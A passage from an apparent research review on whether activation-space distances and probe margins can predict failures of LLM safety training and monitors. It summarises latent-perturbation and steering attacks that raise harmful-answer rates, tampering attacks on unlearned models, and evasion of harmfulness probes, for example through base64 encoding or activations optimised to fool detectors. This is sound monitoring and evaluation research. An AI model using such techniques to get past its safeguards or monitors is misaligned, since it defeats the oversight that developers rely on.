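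The trick fails because of this division. Both (3, 0) and (0.3, 0) become (1.41, 0), so the next layer receives the same vector with or without the shrinking, and the weight meant to undo the shrinking makes the result ten times too large. The safe point has no such error, and because the error differs from point to point, no single change to the weights can correct it.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which rotations and reflections of the residual stream leave a model's function unchanged. If the gains differ between axes, an RMSNorm model allows only reordering the axes and flipping their signs. LayerNorm models allow reordering the axes and flipping all signs together. When Sweeney applied the allowed changes to seven models, their token scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently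 in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by 105.8. According to *ARO* (2026), an RMSNorm model without separate gains allows any rotation, provided that every matrix that touches the stream rotates with it. None of these changes alters the Euclidean distance or angle between two activations, so both measures are well defined within one layer of the residual stream.

Distances measured elsewhere in the model are less reliable. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that the normalisation gains can be folded into the next layer's weights without changing the model's function. This rescales single axes, as in the example, so a distance measured just after normalisation depends on where the software stores the gains. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that a different network can compute the same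 function as the model with each layer's residual stream multiplied by its own positive constant. That network is not a standard transformer, since it has to rescale the residual stream between layers, but its existence is a reason not to compare a distance of 10 at one layer with a distance of 10 at another.

There is even more freedom inside an attention head. The head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another by their dot product, and stretching all the keys while shrinking the queries to match does not change that product. Most current models also rotate queries and keys to encode position, which restricts the stretching, but Yao and colleagues prove that both lengths and cosines can still change. One published method saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard keys for different tokens in two models that compute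 the same function.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances in that model are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such facts should be treated as specific to that training run until someone shows that they recur in others. For a monitor attached to one fixed model, the objection seems to me only partly right. The monitor can use whatever coordinates the model has, but its designer has to test against the model's behaviour whether nearness in them means anything.

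### Distance and the next token

Two studies compare activation distances with what models predict. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, asked whether ten models put the same 200 sentence openings near to and far from each other. Picozzi measured the distance between two openings in two ways. One was the cosine distance between activations. The other was the Fisher–Rao distance between next-token distributions *p* and *q*,

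*d* = 2 arccos Σ √(*p*(*a*) *q*(*a*)),

where the sum runs over tokens *a*. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and *π* for distributions with no token in common. Between pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.88 for output distances and 0.62 for activation distances in the middle layers.

Picozzi then distorted the activations with random invertible maps and compensated for them downstream, so that the outputs stayed the same. As the distortion grew, agreement between models fell on three measures of activation similarity, while agreement on output distances necessarily stayed constant, to machine precision. The maps go beyond what normalisation allows in a residual stream, so the experiment shows how fragile the activation measures are in principle. The agreement of 0.62 between undistorted models is evidence in favour of these measures, since separately trained models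 would be unlikely to agree that well if the geometry were arbitrary.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked within single models, layer by layer. They ran sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each pair of passages, they compared the distance between activations near the end with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted next-token distributions *p* and *q*, Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)). They used a symmetric version of the divergence, which stays the same when *p* and *q* are swapped.

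At a position where the passages had different tokens, angle was unrelated to prediction in the early layers and became positively correlated with it in roughly the last third of the layers. Euclidean distance never predicted reliably, since its correlation varied between negative and zero and was close to zero in the late layers.

Haim and McNamee also ran a causal test, using 144 prompts asking which month falls a given number of months after another. In the late layers, turning the last token's activation towards the average direction for a different month, without changing its length, shifted the model's preference to that month. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. Normalisation probably explains much of this, because the model divides out the vector's length before it scores the tokens.

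At the final token of each passage, which was always a full stop, both Euclidean distance and angle tracked the model's predictions more closely the deeper the layer. This setup is closer to how safety researchers work. Arditi and colleagues, for example, read their refusal direction at template tokens, which are also the same for every prompt. Euclidean distance may therefore do better in safety work than the main result suggests. But the study included no harmful requests, and a model can make similar predictions for one token and still give different answers.

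### Features of the activations and features of the model

A distance that stays the same under every change of coordinates can still measure something the model never uses. Interpretability researchers distinguish features of the activations, which are patterns in how the activations vary, from features of the model, which are patterns its later computations depend on.

A layer of ten units can approximate *x*², with different units responding to different values of *x*. The activations for 3 and −3 can then be far apart, even though the next layer uses only one combination of the units, which equals about 9 for both. Someone who studied only the activations would find two distant groups that the model doesn't distinguish.

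Structure in the activations can also come from the data. If every input pair (*x*, *y*) in a dataset lies on a curve, the activations will trace a curve too, even if the model treats *x* and *y* as unrelated. Differences in style between datasets may have shaped the 55 probes of Shah and colleagues in the same way.

This worry fits results from Mazaheri, who gave Qwen3.6-27B the same passages with different questions, only some of which required the model to work out the passage's language. A single linear classifier identified the language in 57.5% of cases even when the question didn't require it, compared with 9% when Mazaheri shuffled the labels. In a separate test, three components of the model shifted a readout of the hidden variable by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. So neither the presence of information nor the size of a shift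 in its readout shows how much the model uses that information.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on it. If removing the direction changes the output, as it does with the refusal direction, the model presumably uses it. This is good evidence, though a vector that only roughly matches the model's own feature would also have some effect. It doesn't show that equal steps along the vector carry equal risk.

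Another reply is that a description can be useful even if the model divides things up differently. A model might treat colour and shape as separate variables while a researcher's method finds four clusters, one for each combination of red or blue with square or circle, but the researcher can still tell when a red square is present. I find this the stronger reply for monitoring, because a monitor needs only a correlation with failure. But the correlation may break when the inputs change, which is the concern of premise 4.

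*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a case for using distance. It argues that a model can represent a feature as a curved surface, and that cosine similarity can then reflect how closely two values of the feature are related, through the shortest path between them along the surface. The paper tests the theory's main assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and model activations. If the theory is right, nearby points can have related meanings, but a straight line between distant points may cut across the surface instead of following it. Points with related meanings also don't necessarily share the same risk of failure.

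### Distances tied to outputs

We could instead define distance using the model's outputs. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product *x·y* with *x*ᵀ*My*, choosing the matrix *M* so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Language and gender are two such concepts, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. They call the result a causal inner product and use *M* = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹, where the covariance is computed over the unembedding vectors *γ* of the whole vocabulary.

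That formula compares unembedding vectors. For two final activations, the matching squared distance is

(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)ᵀ Cov(*γ*) (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂).

This equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between the two activations' scores for each token. A change that raises every token's score equally therefore adds no distance, and the matrix *A* from earlier cancels out.

In Llama-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this measure. Adding the male-to-female vector to the final activation of "Long live the" changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen". In a similar test, adding the vector did not change the preference for capital letters.

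*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicularity is almost automatic. The same transformation produced it for categories of random words, including one with "toaster" and "penguin", and for untrained unembedding vectors. It also made words for joy and sadness nearly perpendicular, though we would expect them to point in opposite directions. The steering test is open to the same objection, because adding one concept's vector to the final activation changes another concept's score in proportion to their causal inner product, which is near zero for most pairs anyway. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable, which seems unreliable without a comparison to random concepts.

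The method has more basic limits for safety. It covers only the final layer, and it needs concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, but "harmful" and "harmless" answers differ in far more than one token. The theory also leaves one free number per axis in the choice of *M*, and Park and colleagues set each one to 1 for convenience.

Picozzi extends output distance to earlier layers. For a small change *δ* to an activation,

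KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Gδ*, with *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*.

The matrix *J* describes how the final activation responds to small changes at the chosen layer. *H* is again a covariance of unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its probability. Distance measured this way is small in directions that barely affect the output and large in directions that affect it strongly. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of the measured change in output to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula holds only for small steps, and a refused prompt may be far from compliance.

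The same matrix gives the smallest disturbance that achieves a chosen effect. If *q* is the gradient of some score and we want to raise that score by *b*, the best step is

*δ* = *b* *B*⁻¹*q* / (*q*ᵀ*B*⁻¹*q*), with *B* = *G* + *αR*.

The term *αR* is added because *G* often has no usable inverse. In practice *R* is the identity matrix, which makes the step depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates again. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and transformed *R* to match, the step stayed the same to within 10⁻¹². When *R* was instead reset to the identity matrix in the new coordinates, the typical error was larger than the step itself.

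These measures take far more computation than Euclidean distance, which needs only one subtraction per axis and a sum. Multiplying a single vector by *G* takes two passes of automatic differentiation through the rest of the network, and finding one best step can take up to 85 such multiplications at the precision Picozzi analyses. The full calculation fitted on a GPU for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but parts of the calculation for a 6.9-billion-parameter model had to move to the CPU.

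Output distances also depend only on the next token, so two refusals can be far apart if they open with different words, and a harmful answer can be very close to a harmless one if both open with "Here". A true distance to failure would have to replace the next-token distribution with the probability that the whole answer is harmful. Estimating that probability can take thousands of samples per request, as it did for Angell and colleagues, and the researcher then has a direct measurement of the risk for that prompt and doesn't need a distance to predict it.

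## How far activations must move before behaviour changes

According to premise 3, failure becomes less likely as an activation gets further from the failure region. Researchers can test part of this by moving an activation a known amount while the model runs and watching the output. Many moves have little effect until they pass some threshold, which depends heavily on the direction. If risk were graded, the effect would grow gradually with the size of the move.

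### Plateaus and jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in a straight line from one prompt to another. They recorded the last token's activation after the model's first layer for each of two prompts. Call these activations *A* and *B*. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced *A* with

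*A* + *α*(*B* − *A*)

for 50 values of *α* between 0 and 1. At *α* = 0 the run is unchanged, and at *α* = 1 the activation is *B*. For each value, they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved from its position in the normal run. They divided this by the distance at *α* = 1, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

For prompts with different continuations, the curve for Qwen2-0.5B looked more like a step than the straight line it would be if the output changed in proportion to the displacement. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The model's top prediction was "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. As *α* rose, the output hardly changed, then changed sharply over a short stretch, then levelled off. The gap between the model's scores for the two predicted words followed a similar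 curve, so the jump was a real change in the model's prediction.

For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region, where small moves barely change the output, and that dissimilar prompts occupy different regions. The straight lines are weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because every curve is defined to end at 1, which makes a small total change look the same as a large but gradual one.

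The researchers then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books through two families of models, OLMo and Qwen2. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus are a product of training. Maps of two-dimensional slices of the space showed the same development in OLMo-7B, as smooth blends of output gave way to solid blocks with sharp edges.

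The model's internal state can also change a lot before its output does. Many of its units act as gates that switch sign as their input changes. Moving between two dissimilar prompts flipped hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer, but the output appeared to cross only one boundary.

These results have several limits for safety work:

- The main experiments used models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.
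- When they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curve was smoother, though it still had a clear jump. Safety researchers often read activations at later layers than that.
- In the test on unrelated passages, they replaced only the last token's activation, and the earlier tokens still came from the first passage. The end of the line was therefore not a state that the second passage would have produced.
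- None of the example prompts was a harmful request. We have to assume that the change from refusing to complying resembles the change from "quiet" to "a".

Gao and colleagues' random pushes give some support to that last assumption. They also had little effect on refusals until resistance dropped over a narrow range.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that the plateaus occur because the model's layers funnel disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. It reports a cluster of separate basins, which distinguish real activations from synthetic ones with similar statistics. Steering moved activations from one basin to another. Adjusting the steering strength to carry activations across made the model significantly more likely to produce words in the target language than using a fixed strength. This result favours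 some kind of distance measure, because it suggests that activations differ in how hard a push they need. The relevant distance would then be to the edge of the basin, which can differ greatly from the distance to the average of some group of harmful prompts.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The lines in Janiak and colleagues' experiments all led towards another prompt's activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared many kinds of direction. They rotated an activation *a* towards a direction *d* while keeping its length constant:

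*a*(*α*) = cos(*α*) *a* + sin(*α*) ‖*a*‖ *d*⊥/‖*d*⊥‖.

Here *α* is the angle of rotation and *d*⊥ is the part of *d* perpendicular to *a*. They rotated activations at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median exceeds a threshold.

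In Gemma-2-9B, rotating activations by 30 degrees towards a direction for poverty was enough to change the subject of a story. A rotation of this size moves an activation by about half its length. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", the model originally described a person interested in moving to Austin, Texas. After the rotation, it described a person too poor to buy food.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had planned to use one threshold for every direction, but the directions differed too much in their effect. The most responsive were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, measured by the KL divergence between next-token predictions. Some directions never reached the threshold and others passed it after a tiny rotation, so the researchers switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

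They then asked whether the model gives special treatment to directions that represent concepts. They computed 33 such directions as differences in means, for concepts such as gender, wealth, French or a programming language. For each pair with little overlap, they rotated activations towards each direction alone and towards mixtures of the two. If *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the breaking angles for the pure directions, and *α* is the breaking angle for a mixture whose proportions depend on *φ*, they fitted the exponent *p* in

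(sin *α* cos *φ* / sin *α*₁)*ᵖ* + (sin *α* sin *φ* / sin *α*₂)*ᵖ* = 1.

When *p* = 2, the breaking points form an ellipse, and a mixture of the two directions has as much effect as a pure direction once we allow for each axis's sensitivity. When *p* is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so an activation has to move further along a mixture than along either pure direction.

The median exponent for concept directions was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B and above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It was about 2 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations, which share the statistics of the concept directions but not their meaning. As the researchers turned the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This is fairly good evidence that the models respond specially to something close to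 these directions.

The effect is small, though. If two directions are equally sensitive and *p* is 2.3, the formula implies that an equal mixture needs a sine only about 5% larger than either direction alone to break the plateau. The 70-fold range in sensitivity affects distance measurements much more than the exponent does.

The exponent is mainly interesting for what it suggests about what causes the plateaus. In theory, a model can store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with each other somewhat. To correct that interference without erasing real signals, the model would have to respond more to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that the plateaus could have other causes, such as a general robustness that models learn in training. Their preliminary searches for directions with high exponents also found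 some that did not behave like features. The plateaus they found in Gemma-2-9B are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Gemma was an exception, though differences in method or model version may explain the conflict.

### Why equal distances carry unequal risk

Suppose the average activation for harmful answers is at (5, 5), as in the graph-paper example, and that the model gives a harmful answer whenever the first coordinate exceeds 4. The second coordinate has no effect. Two refused prompts have activations at (2, 5) and (3.9, 2.2). Both are about 3 units from the harmful-answer average, but the first would have to move 2 units to produce a harmful answer and the second only 0.1. Distance to the average doesn't reflect this difference because it weights both coordinates equally.

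A measure that weights each direction by its effect on the output would handle this example. Picozzi's output distance does this, but it is based on how the output responds to very small steps. Near the middle of a plateau, small steps have little effect in any direction, so two activations could look equally insensitive even if one is much nearer to an edge. Finding the edge requires larger moves in many directions.

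Plateaus also affect which risks a distance could predict. If a plateau were perfectly flat, every activation on it would have the same chance of failure when someone samples its prompt repeatedly, so the distance to the edge could not help predict that risk. It could still help predict whether rewording the prompt would cause a failure, because rewording moves the activation and could carry it over the edge.

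The plateau experiments are evidence against a smooth relation between displacement and the typical output, but they do not show whether rare failures become gradually more common as an activation approaches the edge of a plateau. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers that appeared only once in thousands of samples. An increase in the chance of failure from one in a million to one in a thousand would be very important for safety, but it might barely show on a curve of distances between final activations.

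### Worst-case directions

Most random moves have almost no effect on any particular behaviour. In a space with 4,096 axes, a random move of 64 units typically covers only about 1 unit along a given direction. A plateau can therefore be wide in nearly every direction but very narrow in one. If people are searching for failures, the distance along that narrow direction matters most.

In an early study of models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) showed how much control such directions can give. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, changing the activation of a single input token could determine more than 100 output tokens exactly. The length of output that Fort could control grew in proportion to the number of activations changed. Changing the input text gave far less control. In a 70-million-parameter model,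 it took about eight input tokens to determine one output token.

Fort's explanation is that an activation contains many more adjustable numbers than the model needs to determine its next token. In most of the models, fixing one bit of output took about 15 to 30 bits of control over the activations. The target outputs were random strings of tokens, so the study did not measure safety. Fort also set no limit on how far the activations could move. The results show that almost any output can be reached from almost any starting point, though the activations may have to move a long way.

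Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a reason why particular directions are so effective: interference between overlapping features. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and is represented by a vector *vᵢ* of length 1, reading feature *j* by projection returns

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vⱼ*·*vᵢ*),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the sum stays small. But a change spread over many features can make these small contributions add up, and so alter the reading of *j* by a large amount.

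In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues used these overlaps to predict the worst direction in advance. The predicted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the most damaging change found by a separate search. The success rate of attacks transferred between networks also rose from 5% to 98% when the networks arranged their features alike. Image classifiers showed the pattern that the theory predicts, but the study did not include language models. If the same mechanism operates in language models, the smallest change that produces a harmful answer may involve features with no recognisable connection to harm.

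In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared shifting activations in random directions with shifting them in directions chosen to favour a harmful answer. They tested 12 open language models on 100 harmful requests, disturbing one layer at a time, and used another model to judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew unsafe answers from two models with safety training when the researchers disturbed the most fragile layer.

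| Model | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% |

Even the random directions succeeded on 89% and 96% of requests if we count a request as a success when disturbing at least one layer worked. This count is generous because it allows about 30 attempts per request.

Gu and colleagues describe these disturbances as small and conclude that safety training lacks local robustness. But each disturbance was as long as the activation itself, because they scaled it to have the same mean and spread. Adding a vector of that length at a right angle turns the activation by 45 degrees, more than the rotation that changed the subject of the story in Gemma. They also repeated the disturbance for every token of the answer. Their results are therefore compatible with wide plateaus, and are better evidence that direction matters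 than that failure is close by.

More local evidence comes from their map of how the probability of the original answer changed as they moved activations gradually in the two kinds of direction. The probability changed much more sharply along the chosen direction, but the map came from only 20 examples in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B.

Further training can make these failures harder to trigger. When Gu and colleagues trained models to keep their original answers despite disturbances, the disturbances' average success rate around the most fragile layer fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

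A monitor faces a further problem, because an adversary can optimise activations to look harmless to a detector while the behaviour stays harmful.

### Side effects of steering

Deliberately harmful disturbances are an extreme test. Developers also move activations for ordinary reasons, such as making a model more helpful or controlling the format of its output. If safety depended only on how far activations moved towards harm, steering them towards something unrelated should be fairly safe.

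Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They computed one steering vector from harmless instructions to make the models more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard data format. They then gave the models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. It reduced refusals of harmless requests, its intended effect, only from 2% to 0%.

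JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. This is more surprising than the effect of compliance steering, because compliance is obviously related to refusal. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated jailbreak method succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2-7B without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

Xiong and colleagues explain this as a loss of safety margin. Suppose a model refuses when a score *w·h* is high enough. Adding *αv* to the activation *h* changes every prompt's score by the same amount, *α*(*w·v*). If that amount is negative, every harmful request moves closer to the threshold, and those already near it cross. On this account, distance to the threshold would predict failure, and a good test would be whether the requests nearest the threshold fail first.

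The evidence they give for the account is weaker than such a test. They used a method called t-SNE to draw a flat map of the activations at layer 30, then added a line to separate harmful from harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests to the harmless side of the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But as with Gao and colleagues' maps, the line need not match any boundary in the full space. Position on the map is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the two percentages are almost equal even though compliance steering caused the largest increases in harmful answers.

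Li, Fastowski and colleagues studied more traits and larger models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards or away from nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate. In their most striking example, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of plain harmful requests. Steering it towards awareness of itself as a text model raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak as well raised it to 80%.

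The rise from 4% to 42% is much larger than usual. Li and colleagues report that the change without a jailbreak was usually under 15 percentage points, and for Qwen2.5-14B it averaged 3.3 points over all traits and strengths. Some vectors made the models safer. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced attack success, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, although the latter also made the models refuse more harmless requests. A trait's meaning therefore did not reliably predict its effect on safety.

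The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor of attack success. Across the nine vectors in each model, attack success was generally lower when the cosine was higher. On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. Under one jailbreak template, it was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but it was 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B. This is some of the best evidence that geometry can predict changes in safety, although nine vectors per model is a small sample.

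Li and colleagues tested causation by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The cosine predicts the effect well, but the component it measures seems to cause only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

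The effect of a given cosine also varied widely between models. Under the jailbreak template, the estimated effect was about five times as large in Qwen2.5-32B as in Llama-2-7B. Some of this difference may come from the lengths of the steering vectors, which don't affect the cosine. But each model would still need its own safety limit on the angle.

### Internal attacks as a predictor

The best argument for measuring worst-case distance is that it might reveal weaknesses no known prompt exploits. There are too many possible prompts to test them all. If a small change to a model's activations makes it fail, the model may also be easy to break with an unfamiliar prompt.

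*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. Each version had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The versions came from eight unlearning methods, most of which supplied versions from eight stages of training. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on every version and measured how much each attack raised the version's score on a multiple-choice test of the forbidden knowledge.

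Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal vectors within a fixed size limit, one deleted some of its weights, and three trained it further. The two that disturbed internal vectors come closest to measuring worst-case distance. They measure how much damage is possible within the size limit, whereas worst-case distance is the size of the smallest disturbance that causes damage.

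Success with these two attacks correlated positively with success in the prompt attacks, as did success after deleting weights or further training on harmless text. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, so different attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues also used four attacks on a version to predict the success of the most successful prompt attack on it, which was not one of the four. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks.

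Fine-tuning on biology texts gave a cautious estimate of the worst case, since the better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. But the estimate can be far too high. For the best version made with representation rerouting, the strongest prompt attack raised the test score from 0.26 to 0.28, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 0.66. A method called RMU did better against tampering (0.57) but worse against prompts (0.34), so choosing between the two by resistance to tampering would have meant choosing the one weaker against prompts.

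The correlations also come from fewer than 65 independent cases, because all 65 versions started from the same model and most were successive stages of the same few training runs. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not use their p-values as formal tests.

A harder test used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the researchers could not see this attack, so it was the one most like a real surprise. The correlations were weaker. Deleting weights and training on harmless text still clearly predicted the attack's success, but attacks on internal vectors, the measure most like a distance, did not. Fine-tuning still matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

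The results also did not carry over reliably to another task. After Che and colleagues accounted for the general correlation between the two tests, success in recovering answers to the original biology test only weakly predicted performance on the institute's own biology evaluation.

They also studied jailbreaks directly, using nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of five standard prompt attacks on every version except one, which its makers had trained to comply with everything. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those prompt attacks, though this may reflect the small number of models. It did correlate with the success of a private jailbreak method that works over several turns of conversation.

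This is a reasonable case for auditors to include internal attacks when they compare whole models. It gives much less support to a monitor that scores individual prompts. Che and colleagues designed each attack to work across many questions at once, so their results measure a model's overall vulnerability. A model could be easy to break with internal attacks even if each prompt's distance from failure did not help predict which prompt would fail first.

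## Reading a probe's margin as a probability of harm

A monitor for individual prompts needs a score that an operator can act on, and researchers often use a probe's margin. In one simple case, a large margin on the harmful side means a high probability of harm, and a large margin on the safe side is strong evidence of safety. This reading relies on assumptions about how the activations are spread out and how common harm is, and both are often wrong for real monitors.

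### When the margin gives the odds

Suppose the safe activations at some layer follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean *μ*₀, the unsafe ones follow another with mean *μ*₁, and both have the same covariance *C*. Let *π* be the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of harm at an activation *h* are

log [P(unsafe | *h*)/P(safe | *h*)] = log [*p*₁(*h*)/*p*₀(*h*)] + log [*π*/(1 − *π*)],

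where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the densities of the unsafe and safe distributions. The logarithm of each density contains the term −½*h*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*h*. Because the covariances are equal, these terms cancel, and everything left is linear in *h*:

log-odds = *w·h* + *b* + log [*π*/(1 − *π*)], with *w* = *C*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

The offset *b* doesn't depend on *h*. Since the margin is (*w·h* + *b*)/‖*w*‖, the log-odds equal the margin times ‖*w*‖, plus a constant for the base rate. Each unit of margin multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor, so risk falls steadily with distance, as premise 3 requires.

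Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, fits this linear formula directly. It requires the log-odds to be linear but doesn't require the Gaussian assumption. Some other methods, such as support vector machines, produce margins that can't be read as probabilities until someone fits a function to convert them.

If safe and unsafe activations are equally common and have means of 0 and 4 along a single axis, each with a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds of harm at position *x* are 4*x* − 8. At *x* = 3, the log-odds are 4, which means odds of about 55 to 1, or a 98% probability of harm.

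Now suppose that the probe and the activation stay the same, but only one case in 10,000 is unsafe. The base-rate term is about −9.2, so the log-odds at 3 fall to −5.2 and the probability to about 0.5%. The probability reaches 50% only at 4.3, beyond the average unsafe activation. A monitor that flagged only the cases more likely than not to be unsafe would miss about 62% of the unsafe ones.

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, doesn't reflect this change. It is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example it is 0.998 at either base rate. Developers usually train probes on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so the resulting probabilities are for a setting where about half of all cases are harmful. An operator could correct for this by adding a constant, but would need to know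 the true base rate to choose it.

The assumption of equal spread matters as well. If the unsafe activations have a spread of 2 instead of 1, the squared terms no longer cancel, and at equal base rates the log-odds are

(3*x*² + 8*x* − 16)/8 − log 2.

This curve is lowest near −1.3, where the probability of harm is about 3%. Further out, the probability rises again, to 33% at −4 and 84% at −5, because the wider distribution has more of its cases far out on both sides. A linear probe would score −5 as the safest of these positions. Only about 3 in 100,000 activations of either kind lie below −4, so this mistake would rarely matter for ordinary prompts, but it could for unusual ones, including attacks, which may produce activations far from the training data.

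### Ranking, calibration and robustness

A probe's score ranks well if unsafe cases tend to score above safe ones. It is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% are in fact unsafe. It is robust if it keeps these properties on new inputs, on new models and under attack. Operators also need an alarm threshold that gives similar error rates on new data. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged but can ruin the calibration, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a probe's probabilities are right.

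*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties separately for a score of harmful intent on Llama-3.1-8B. The score comes from attention patterns and boosted decision trees instead of a linear boundary, but it is also a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. On familiar prompts, its AUROC was 0.985, and its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.045 on average. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.850, which is still useful, but the average difference rose to 0.366.

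Even on familiar prompts, the probe's log-odds were nearly twice as extreme as they should have been. At that scale, log-odds of 4, which imply a probability of 98%, would correspond to about 90%. Refitting the scale and offset on labelled examples reduced the average error on familiar prompts from 0.045 to 0.009, and also helped on five of the changed sets. But on English prompts that had been translated into another language and back, where the original score was already fairly well calibrated, refitting raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171.

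Differences in the share of harmful prompts between sets explained much of the trouble with thresholds. When Luo and colleagues reweighted each set so that harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, a threshold from the familiar prompts had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. The gaps were larger for two other kinds of detector after the same correction.

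Some changes destroyed the ranking itself. When the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. Recalibration cannot repair that. Logistic regression, a linear readout, matched the decision trees on familiar prompts but averaged only 0.55 across the changed sets, compared with 0.75 for the trees. Margins also come from linear readouts, so they may have the same weakness.

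### What probes learn from their training data

The best-known evidence against harmfulness probes comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained support vector machines on last-token activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. The table shows the results on other prompts.

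| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
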